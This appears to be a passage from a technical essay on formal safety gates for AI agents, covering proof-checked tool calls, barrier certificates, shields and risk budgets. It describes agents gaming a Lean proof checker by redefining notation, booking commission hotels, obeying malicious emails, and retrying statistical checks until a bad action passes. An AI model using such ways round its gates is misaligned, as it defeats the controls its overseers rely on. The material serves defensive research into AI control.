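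The agent runs inside the gate, called the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. Each tool has a model *D*, where *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, may pass through or end in state *s′*. The model must cover every answer an outside service might give and any relevant changes that other people cause during the call.

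When the agent requests a call, the Airlock derives a statement that the agent must prove, called the *obligation*. If *v* is what the agent can see, the obligation is:

For every active state *s* that looks like *v* and satisfies *C*, the model allows at least one *s′*, and every *s′* it allows satisfies *C*.

The agent must therefore show that the call is safe in every situation it cannot rule out. The call must also have at least one possible outcome, because if a model allowed none, "every outcome satisfies *C*" would be trivially true. A similar problem let a condition with an empty field pass through Moon and Varshney's pipeline.

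The agent writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics, or has another program write it. A small checker verifies the proof. If the proof fails, the call doesn't run, and the agent receives an error message and can try again. Since the world may change while the agent works on a proof, the obligation can also cover a fixed number of steps by the control program. The Airlock won't run the call after those steps have passed.

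The Airlock has to write the obligation itself, because an agent that supplied the statement could redefine the notation so that a claim that looked difficult meant only "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system this way.

### A trip for at most €2,000

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels that an agreed language model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a separate €300 fee, which it pays to the agency when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted.

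The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. It also blocks the agent from sending the passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's motive or the attack to block these actions.

The agent then books one night for €900. Suppose it books a second for €800, which brings the total to €1,700, and requests a third for €400. The booking tool's model allows two values for the total during this call: €1,700 before the Airlock records the commitment and €2,100 afterwards. The obligation therefore requires both

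1,700 ≤ 2,000 and 2,100 ≤ 2,000.

The second inequality is false, so a sound checker will never accept a proof of the obligation, however capable the agent is. A request for €300 would pass.

A fixed cap per night could also protect the budget. With a cap of €600, a three-night trip costs at most €1,800. But that cap would forbid spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the next two, a total of €1,900. The invariant allows this because it limits only the total.

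This freedom has a drawback. If no suitable hotel costs €300 or less, the agent has committed €1,700 to a trip it cannot complete. The contract will end at its deadline and return the €300 fee to the family, but that does not give them a third night. A stricter invariant could reserve money for the remaining nights, as the earlier one did for shutting down the jobs. If a hotel guarantees a price of €400 a night, the contract could require

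*spent* + 400 × *nights left* ≤ 2,000.

The first booking would pass, since 900 + 800 = 1,700. The second would fail, since 1,700 + 400 = 2,100, and the agent would have to find a room for at most €700.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. Their proof is the induction described above, applied to each tool call and each step of the control program. A further theorem extends the result from the Airlock's records to the world. The full guarantee has seven assumptions:

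| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof that 2,100 ≤ 2,000 |
| Tool models include every state a call can produce | A booking adds a fee that the model omits |
| The contract starts within its clauses, and the control program preserves them | The agent inherits €2,500 of earlier commitments |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes €300 to €3,000 after the check |
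| The records remain true of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit |
| The clauses express the intended protection | They allow a hotel booking on the wrong dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the family's credit card |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. The last one, isolation, supports *complete mediation*, the security principle that every access to a protected resource must pass through the same check. Complete mediation would also require the Airlock to hold the account's credentials, because isolating the agent would not stop the company's bookkeeper from spending from the same account.

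To keep the records true, the design uses the same kind of strengthening as *paid* + *pending*. The Airlock records the maximum amount of a payment before it asks the payment provider to authorise it. If the provider never charges more than that maximum, then

amount charged ≤ amount authorised ≤ amount recorded

for every payment. Keeping the recorded total within €2,000 then keeps the real charges within it as well, including charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

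The researchers have published formal definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4, with the assumptions stated explicitly. Lean can verify that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a hotel or bank will behave as modeled. The researchers have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or how much useful work those agents complete.

### Ten contracts

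The theorem covers one agent under one contract. Suppose the company has €20,000 and signs ten contracts, each allowing a different agent to spend up to €5,000. All ten invariants can hold while the agents together spend €50,000, because no contract's state includes the spending under the other nine. Signing a contract is also an action whose effects accumulate, and none of the existing contracts limits how many more the company can sign.

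The company could lower each limit to €2,000. The total would then be safe, but an agent that needed €3,000 would have to stop even if the other nine had spent nothing. A shared record would allow more flexibility. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, for a single contract that uses two payment providers, limiting the sum of the two recorded totals also limits the sum of the real charges. Their result doesn't cover agents that share resources or contracts that delegate work to other contracts, which they leave to a second paper. Separate actors that share one state need conditions on how each may affect the others, which assume-guarantee reasoning supplies.

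### Safe actions that a gate refuses

A cautious model makes the gate block some harmless actions. Suppose the family's agent has committed €1,700 and tries to book a €280 room at a hotel that may add a fee of up to €40. The total could reach €2,020, so the Airlock blocks the booking, even if the hotel would have charged no fee. In the payment design above, recorded amounts also never go down. If the family cancels the €800 booking and gets a full refund, the agent still has only €300 left to spend.

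A more detailed model could avoid some of these refusals. But an invariant of this kind must hold under every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. Barrier certificates can relax that requirement when a small probability of failure is acceptable.

Other refusals are unavoidable if the agent can submit any program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The programs can perform any computation and have no time limit. The gatekeeper needs evidence a machine can check in finite time.

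For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", such evidence can confirm every violation, because someone can run the program until the violation occurs, but it cannot confirm the safety of every safe program. Suppose a program runs some calculation and performs the forbidden operation only if the calculation finishes, in which case it always does so. This program is safe exactly when the calculation runs forever. If every safe program of this kind had a certificate, we could confirm every case in which a calculation never finishes, which contradicts Turing's result on the halting problem.

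Two other rules are harder still. One is a form of noninterference for a single secret bit, and the other requires a program to eventually answer every input. No system of finite evidence can confirm all the violations of either rule, or all the programs that comply with it.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given sound gatekeeper will miss. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the operation. If the gatekeeper's verification code has *n* bits, the program needs about *n* bits plus a fixed number. Every sound gatekeeper fails to certify infinitely many safe programs.

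If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, a gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program for *T* steps in a sandbox. However, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs broke the safety rule. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results are weak reassurance about a capable agent that is trying to get past the gate.

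In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) obtain a related result for agents that repeatedly choose programs and run them. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as a known dangerous one, even if its code differs. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires knowing whether the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can predict this correctly in every case.

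They conclude that filters and certificates can give only imperfect safety. When memory and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes answerable but is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their title goes further than these results. The results rule out perfectly sorting dangerous programs from safe ones, but not every guarantee of safety, since a gate that refused every program would prevent the dangerous ones from running.

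Pérez-Acle makes this distinction precise. A gate can admit every obligatory program and no forbidden ones if some checkable set contains all of the former and none of the latter. For example, the company might oblige its gate to accept only ordinary payments within the budget. Checking such a payment takes one addition and one comparison, so the impossibility results don't apply.

### Whether a proof from the agent helps

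Asking the agent for a proof makes the gate more permissive. A gate that decides every request by itself needs a procedure that always finishes. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if no procedure can decide all the obligations under a contract, every safe gate of this kind must refuse some calls whose obligations are true. The Airlock leaves the search to the agent, so it can accept any call for which the agent finds a proof, including calls that a fixed rule would have refused.

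The limit still applies to obligations that are true but have no proof. Pérez-Acle includes proof-carrying code among the methods that omit infinitely many safe programs. One such program searches for its own certificate. Even a more intelligent agent could not supply that certificate, because none exists in a sound system.

The agent's proof adds little for a simple budget, since the gate can do the arithmetic itself. Moon and Varshney's one-time proof about the gate's code, which uses the same kind of induction, suits this case well. Proofs from the agent are more useful when the clauses are too complicated for one fixed rule, or when such a rule would block too much.

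A designer can avoid many of the impossible questions by checking a program's effects instead of its code. Inside the Airlock, the agent can run any code without a proof, as long as the code cannot reach the outside world. The agent needs a proof only when it calls one of the contract's tools. The program that searches for its own certificate could run there for years, and the gate would not have to check anything until the program tried to make a payment. The difficulty returns if the agent asks to install a program somewhere else, such as on a supplier's server, because the gate will not check what that program does later.

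## Barrier certificates: staying recoverable when outcomes are uncertain

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The car hasn't touched anything yet and has broken no rule, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 m/s.

A gate that checks only whether the next state breaks a rule will detect this too late. It has to block the earlier action that brought the car here, which requires knowing the states from which the car can still be kept safe. Mathematicians call the set of those states the *viability kernel*, and control engineers call it the largest controlled invariant set. For the car, it contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/10, where *v* is the speed. From any state inside the set, at least one action leads to another state inside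 it. From any state outside, every possible sequence of actions ends in a violation, so the gate has failed once it lets the system leave the set, even if no rule has been broken yet.

The company's agent can get into the same position. Suppose the account holds €20,000, wages of €12,000 are due on Friday, and no income will arrive before then. The agent pays invoices of €500 each. After the 17th payment, €11,500 is left. The account is still in credit, the total paid is far below the €20,000 limit, and no wages are late, but the company can no longer pay everyone on Friday. The gate should have kept the balance at or above the wages due.

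### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Computing the viability kernel exactly is too expensive for most systems with many variables. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced a cheaper method in 2004, and developed it with Pappas in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). A *barrier certificate* is a function *B* that gives each state a number and meets three conditions for some threshold *δ*:

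1. *B* ≤ *δ* in every starting state.
2. *B* > *δ* in every unsafe state.
3. If *B* ≤ *δ* now, then *B* ≤ *δ* after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

By induction over the steps, no run crosses the threshold, and proving this doesn't require working out which states the system can reach. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) cites a standard result that a system is safe against every allowed disturbance exactly when such a function exists. Every safe system therefore has a certificate, though finding it may be hard.

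A barrier certificate describes a system whose behaviour is already fixed, whereas a gate influences what happens next. For that, engineers use a *control barrier function* *h*, which by convention has the opposite sign: *h* ≥ 0 means safe. From every state with *h* ≥ 0, at least one available action must satisfy

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1,

and the gate allows only actions that do. Each step can use up at most the fraction *γ* of the remaining margin, so *h* never falls below zero.

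For the car, let *h* be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and let *γ* be 0.5. The car starts 100 m away at 20 m/s, and each second the driver proposes to keep going at the same speed:

| Distance now | *h* now | Lowest *h* allowed next | *h* after one more second at 20 m/s | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 30 | 40 | allows |
| 80 m | 40 | 20 | 20 | allows |
| 60 m | 20 | 10 | 0 | blocks |

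At 60 m the car has to start slowing down. Full braking keeps *h* at 20, because the stopping distance then shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the wall. With *γ* = 1, the gate would let the car continue until it was 40 m away and then require full braking. A smaller *γ* makes the gate require braking earlier, which leaves a margin for worn brakes or a poor distance reading but slows the journey.

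The choice of *h* matters more than the choice of *γ*. If *h* were the plain distance to the wall, the gate would let the car drive at full speed from 80 m to 60, 40 and then 20 m. The rule would then require the car to be at least 10 m from the wall one second later, but full braking would leave it only 2.5 m away. Every earlier step would have passed the check, yet the car would have no permitted action left, so plain distance is not a control barrier function.

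### What to do instead of the rejected action

Refusing the driver's request doesn't stop the car, so a program has to apply the brakes. Engineers call this program a *backup controller*. A *shield* is a gate that restricts the agent to permitted actions or replaces a rejected action with a safe one.

A shield with a backup controller can work without an explicit *h*. Before it allows an action, it simulates that action followed by the backup. If the backup would bring the system safely to rest, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield runs the backup immediately, which the previous check showed would work from the current state. The shield can therefore reject actions that would keep the system inside the viability kernel, because a different manoeuvre might recover from a state where the backup can't.

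In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to serve as both the monitor and the backup for other agents. In one test, an agent had to get a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and had time to remove only five items. The cart is recoverable if removing its five most expensive items would bring it below $50, so an agent that removes a cheap item first can make the target unreachable. The trained model succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

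Pandya and colleagues also ran a larger test in simulated driving, where the trained model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. When they instead used a monitor trained only to predict whether the very next action would cause a crash, it often raised the alarm too late for any backup to help. Their own monitor recognised only 56% of the actions after which its backup would fail, so it makes safety more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many office tasks lack.

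For software agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists dry runs, staged execution, compensating actions such as rollbacks, and human approval before irreversible steps. The simplest backup is to stop. That works for the company's invoices, which can usually wait a day, but stopping the payroll refresh means nobody gets paid. The backup for payroll is the clerk's manual export, which gets worse with disuse. If the clerk needs ten working days to relearn the export and payday is six days away, the company is in the same position as the car 30 m from the wall. The earlier rule that someone must run payroll by hand every 90 days keeps this backup working.

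### When outcomes are random

The guarantees discussed so far must hold for every outcome the model allows. If a booking might fail or an email might go astray, that standard can forbid nearly every action, so a designer may prefer to bound the probability of harm instead.

Let *B* be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose that, whatever the current state, the expected value of *B* after the next step is no higher than its current value. The sequence of values is then called a *supermartingale*, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *B*. If each run stops at its first unsafe state, the average final value of *B* still can't exceed the starting value. The final value is at least 1 in runs that reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least the share of runs that reached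 one. That share therefore can't exceed the starting value. If the starting value is 0.001, the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 in 1,000, however long it lasts.

This is an attractive result for a gate. Each action needs only a certificate that it does not raise the expected value of *B*, and together those certificates limit the risk of the whole run. As Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, put it, the function reduces a global property to a local condition at each step. (They also built a monitor that raises an alarm when the real system stops meeting that condition, as it may if the world model is wrong.)

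The difficulty is that the condition is very demanding. If every action carries the same small, independent chance of disaster, disaster is certain in the long run, and no such function can start below 1. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, remark that safety over an infinite horizon is hard to achieve for most practical systems. Engineers therefore often let the expected value rise by a small amount *c* at each step. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, give the bound for *T* steps, which is the starting value plus *cT*. With a starting value of 0.001 and *c* = 0.00001:

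| Steps | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011, or 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.101, or about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.001, which says nothing |

The true risk may be far below the bound. Santoyo and colleagues prove a tighter bound for systems that tend to drift back towards safety. If the expected next value is at most (1 − *r*)*B* + *c*, with *r* at least as large as *c*, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.00001)*ᵀ*. That gives 9.6% after 10,000 steps and 63% after 100,000, so the bound is now informative but still too high to be reassuring. Chen and colleagues show that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary for states that are already unsafe, and that relaxing them tightens the bound further.

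All of this still depends on *c*. To get the simple bound down to 1% over 100,000 steps, the company would need *c* to be at most 0.00000009. If *c* stood for the chance that an action causes a disaster, and the company had only its logs as evidence, it would need about 33 million independent actions without a disaster to support that figure with 95% confidence.

The theorem behind a certificate can also be wrong. A 2021 paper stated that one kind of control barrier function for random systems guarantees safety with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample, explains the flaw in the original proof and supplies a modified condition that does guarantee safety. A gate built on the original theorem could have checked every certificate correctly and still let the system become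 unsafe.

### Finding the function

When polynomials describe how a system moves, a computer can search for a polynomial *B*. Each condition on *B* requires some expression never to be negative. A sum of squares is never negative, so if an optimisation program can write the expression as a sum of squares, the condition holds everywhere. Santoyo and colleagues find their functions this way. Polynomials of higher degree usually give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

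Neural networks can represent more complicated functions. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers usually train a network to meet the conditions at sampled states, then formally verify that it meets them at all the states in between. Verification is the bottleneck. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports tests on four small systems, and on one with only two dimensions, an earlier method could verify just five of seven certificates. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, reduce the work by checking only the states just ahead while the system runs, but the guarantee then extends less far into the future.

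Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems by considering only *monotone* ones, in which having more of any quantity now never leads to less of any quantity later. They also assume that harm comes from having too much of something. Under these assumptions, if the state with the highest quantities in a group leads somewhere safe, so do the others, so only that state needs checking. They certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes and a 1,000-section model of motorway traffic in about nine. On a population model, the existing tool Fossil 2.0 succeeded with two species but did not succeed within 12 hours with three, while the new method handled 2,000 in about a minute.

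Alavi and colleagues mention total resource use above a threshold as a kind of harm that suits their method. The company's spending fits that description, because a higher total today never makes tomorrow's total lower. But all their examples are physical or biological systems with known variables and a simulator that can run any query.

### Barriers for language-model agents

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to a model's internal activations. It trains a classifier to separate the activations behind safe and unsafe text, uses the classifier as a control barrier function, and shifts the activations back towards the safe side as the model writes. This made attacks on the model succeed less often. The guarantee holds only if the classifier has learned the right boundary, and it covers only what the model writes, so the method would not detect a 17th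 payment if the accompanying text were harmless. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model proposes barrier functions for keeping a car in its lane, and a conventional controller applies them.

Baheri and Wei (2026) come closest to putting a barrier around an agent's tools, in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They reduce the state to a few yes-or-no facts. In their file-system sandbox, these are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files, and has received confirmation, and whether a destructive call has already happened. They assume that one action, "halt", which hands control to a person, is always safe.

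They use 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a margin of error for each estimate. They then calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm that any agent could cause within the horizon, using the worst probabilities within those margins. If the result exceeds the risk budget, the program forbids additional actions in particular states until the result is within the budget. Because the calculation assumes nothing about how the agent chooses actions, the company could replace the model behind the shield without redoing the calculation.

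Baheri and Wei tested the shield with the scripted agent and with three small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family, each at two levels of randomness, and hid malicious instructions in about a quarter of the runs. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of runs ended unsafely, depending on the agent. With it, none of 1,050 runs did. One model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, compared with 3.3% without it, because after the shield blocked its first attempt, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

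A comparison in the same sandbox shows why the margins of error matter. The logs contained no harmful runs, so a shield that used the observed frequencies without margins of error gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and certified the system as risk-free. A simulated adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats an action nobody has tried in a given state as maximally uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm.

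The runs lasted at most ten executed calls, and longer runs would weaken the guarantee. The facts in the state have to capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If they omit something relevant, two histories that the shield can't distinguish may have different probabilities for the next state. If those probabilities can differ by a total of *η*, the bound grows by up to *Tη*/2 over *T* calls. With *η* = 0.01, that adds up to five percentage points over ten calls. Over 200 calls it adds up to 100, at which point the certificate guarantees nothing.

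### Whether open-ended work has a state

A critic can argue that barrier functions can't be applied outside narrow tasks, because they need a defined state and a known set of unsafe states. A car's state includes its position and speed, but an agent told to "sort out the problem with our supplier" deals with contracts, emails and people's expectations. Two engineers would list different relevant facts, and neither could say which combinations are unsafe.

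The best reply is that the shield needs only the facts that determine a particular harm, not a description of the whole task. That list is short because the agent acts through its tools. However complicated the negotiation with the supplier, money leaves the company through the payment tool, so the shield can protect payday by tracking the balance and the wages due. Baheri and Wei use logs to check whether earlier history still helps to predict the next state once the listed facts are known. If it does, the list is incomplete. When they deliberately left out whether the agent had received confirmation, the check found a problem in four of the seven cases it could test. They stress that passing the check never proves a list is complete.

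The reply works only for harms that someone has already named. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of safety checks on agents' tool calls, acknowledges the same restriction. Its guarantees depend on fixed conditions or stated assumptions about probability, and are "not universal semantic safety". This leaves out a lot in the case of the payroll connections, where a list that omitted the clerk would easily pass Baheri and Wei's check because the refresh runs every night and the next state is always easy to predict.

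## Risk budgets and the composition theorems of differential privacy

Suppose each action an agent takes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a specified harm. The chance that a million actions all avoid the harm is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one causes it is about 63%.

A *risk budget* starts from the total instead. The company might accept a 1% chance of the harm over the agent's whole life, and the gate deducts the risk of each approved action until nothing is left. The simplest way to justify the deductions is the *union bound*, which holds for any events:

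P(at least one failure) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a 1% risk budget allows 10,000 actions. The probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the failures are related. When the sum is small and the failures are independent, the true probability is only slightly lower, at 0.995% for 10,000 actions. For a million actions the sum is 1, which is no use as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

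With equal allowances, every budget runs out eventually. To keep an endless sequence within a finite total, the allowances have to shrink. If action *n* gets a share proportional to 1/*n*², the total is finite, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a budget of 1%, action *n* may carry a risk of at most 0.01 × 6/(π²*n*²). The last column shows how many failure-free trials would support that figure with 95% confidence:

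| Action | Allowed risk | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 in 1,000 | 490 |
| 10th | 6 in 100,000 | 49,000 |
| 100th | 6 in 10 million | 4.9 million |
| 1,000th | 6 in a billion | 490 million |

Shrinking the allowances more slowly only delays the problem. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses shares proportional to 1/((*r* + 1) ln²(*r* + 1)), which would leave the 1,000th action about 16 times as much. But if allowances shrink steadily and have a finite total, they must eventually fall faster than 1/*n*.

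Shrinking allowances require far fewer samples when they limit the chance that a test is wrong rather than the chance of harm. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers an agent that keeps proposing changes to its own prompts, memory and tools. Each proposal must pass tests on fresh data, and the *j*th proposal gets an error allowance proportional to 1/*j*². Under Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical bound Lonkar uses, an allowance of 6 in 1,000 for overestimating an average improvement by more than 0.05 requires about 4,100 samples. An allowance of 6 in a billion requires about 15,100, less than four times as many.

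A risk budget has to count failed attempts too. If a statistical check wrongly accepts a bad action 1% of the time and the agent can retry with fresh samples, the agent has a 95% chance of getting the action accepted within 300 attempts. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) therefore counts every attempt at a certificate against one total budget, including those later discarded. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock can leave retries uncounted because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement.

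### Why every answer costs privacy

The best-developed theory of such budgets concerns privacy. Suppose the company lets analysts ask for statistics about its payroll. One asks how many employees earn over €60,000 and gets 12, then asks how many employees other than Anna do and gets 11. Neither answer alone shows whether Anna earns that much, but together they show that she does. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025), attacks of this kind led researchers to conclude that a database has to evaluate each new query in light of the earlier ones.

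*Differential privacy* limits what such answers reveal by adding random noise to them. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *x* and *x′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε P[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, including Anna's record changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%. The system can achieve this for a count by adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, which gives a typical error of 100 people.

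That much noise hides Anna in a single answer. But if an analyst asks the same question 10,000 times and the system adds fresh noise each time, the errors largely average out, and the average answer is typically off by only about 1.4.

### Basic and advanced composition

The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with one dataset to its probability with a neighbouring dataset. The scheduling assistant described earlier offers the later slot 60% of the time if the user has a hospital appointment and 50% otherwise. Offering the later slot has a loss of ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18. Offering the earlier slot has a loss of ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22, which is negative because the offer is evidence against the appointment. The assistant's ε for one offer is 0.22, the larger of the two absolute values.

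*Basic composition* adds up the worst cases. If each of *k* answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private, all of them together are (*k*ε, *k*δ)-differentially private. For 100 offers, this gives a total ε of 22. But a colleague who receives 60 later offers and 40 earlier ones has a loss of only 60 × 0.1823 − 40 × 0.2231 = 2.01, because the evidence partly cancels. (Since *e*^2.01 is about 7.5, this matches the earlier calculation of the odds.)

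*Advanced composition* takes advantage of the cancelling. As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it, the *k* answers together are (ε_total, *k*δ + δ′)-differentially private for any δ′ > 0, where

ε_total = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1)

Suppose ε = 0.01, *k* = 10,000 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Basic composition gives a total ε of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. For advanced composition, √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) is about 526, so the first term is about 526 × 0.01 = 5.26. The second term, *k*ε(e^ε − 1), is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01005, or about 1.0. The total is about 6.3.

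The privacy loss behaves like a random walk with steps of at most 0.01. After 10,000 steps, the walk is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 away from its starting point. The first term allows for 5.26 times that distance, which is enough in all but one case in a million. The second term accounts for the walk's slight upward drift.

An ε of 100 allows one person's record to change a probability by a factor of about 10⁴³, so it guarantees nothing useful. An ε of 6.3 still allows a factor of more than 500, which is weak protection. The saving also requires many queries, because with these values of ε and δ′, basic composition gives the smaller total for up to 28 queries.

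### Filters and odometers

Both theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and the ε of each to be fixed in advance. Real analysts stop early or ask for a more precise answer when a result looks interesting. Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for such cases. A *privacy filter* starts with a fixed budget and halts the queries before the loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget but gives an upper bound on the loss so far after each answer, and with high probability all of these bounds are correct.

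Adding up the ε values actually used gives a valid filter and a valid odometer, but putting those values into the advanced formula doesn't. The formula allows a one-in-a-million chance that the random walk is too high after a preset number of steps, and an analyst who can stop at any time could wait until it is too high.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, found a filter that keeps the square-root saving at almost no extra cost. It halts before the next query would bring

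√(2 ln(1/δ) Σε*ₘ*²) + ½ Σε*ₘ*²

above the budget. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 5.8, the sum of the squares can reach 1. That pays for 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01, 2,500 at 0.02, 100 at 0.1, or a mixture that the analyst chooses along the way. Each query's ε must hold given all the earlier answers.

More exact accounting can make a filter unsafe. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) studies the obvious design, which calculates the exact combined loss of the queries so far and stops when that loss reaches the budget. This design is valid only for restricted families of queries. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports a similar failure when a curve, instead of two numbers, describes the privacy loss.

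### Privacy budgets for a whole session

These theorems apply directly to agents that handle private data, provided something tracks the total privacy loss. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in language-model agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) identify tracking this loss over a whole session, rather than per query, as an open problem.

Some designs now do this for particular tasks. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts using a user's private history. The designer fixes the number of private model calls in advance, and retries count towards that number. In one example, the agent may write four candidate prompts with up to eight calls each, at ε = 0.025 per call. The calls add at most 32 × 0.025 = 0.8 to the total ε, and choosing among the prompts adds another 0.3. *DP-MemView* (2026) instead tracks privacy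 loss at the agent's memory, so repeated uses of stored information count towards one guarantee for the whole conversation.

A better way to save budget is to reuse values that already have noise added. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) studied a medical agent that sends a patient's measurements to outside services. When the agent added new noise for every request, the error in an attacker's estimate fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. Their system, RootGuard, adds noise to the underlying measurements once and calculates every later answer from the noisy values. Calculating from an already private output uses none of the remaining budget, so repeated requests didn't help the attacker. With the same total budget, RootGuard also reduced the error in the medical result from 20.3% to 7.8%.

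The scheduling assistant could do the same by choosing one slot at random for the week and offering it to everyone. This method doesn't reduce the risk from repeated actions, since a second €500 payment costs as much as the first.

### What carries over to harmful actions

A query with ε = 0.01 has a privacy loss of at most 0.01, whatever the data and earlier answers, but an action's risk rarely has a fixed upper limit. Suppose the company's gate assigns a risk of 0.1% to deleting a backup because one in a thousand past deletions caused trouble. Deleting all four copies then counts as 0.4% against the budget, although the fourth deletion leaves the company with no backup.

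The union bound still holds here, but the gate used the wrong probabilities. Each *p* must be the probability of harm in this run, with this agent choosing the actions. An average from the logs is too low if the agent makes deletions at unusually dangerous moments.

The remedy, similar to Whitehouse and colleagues' condition, is to require each charge to bound the action's risk given everything that has happened so far. If the gate can guarantee this, the charges can be added up even when the agent chooses each action after seeing the last result. The expected number of harms is then at most the expected total of the charges, which never exceeds the budget. The chance of at least one harm is no greater than the expected number of harms, so it also stays within the budget. This argument is a barrier certificate in another form. Let *B* equal the remaining budget until harm occurs and 1 afterwards.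 Approving an action with charge *p* lowers *B* by *p* if no harm occurs and raises it to 1 with probability at most *p*, so the expected value of *B* never rises.

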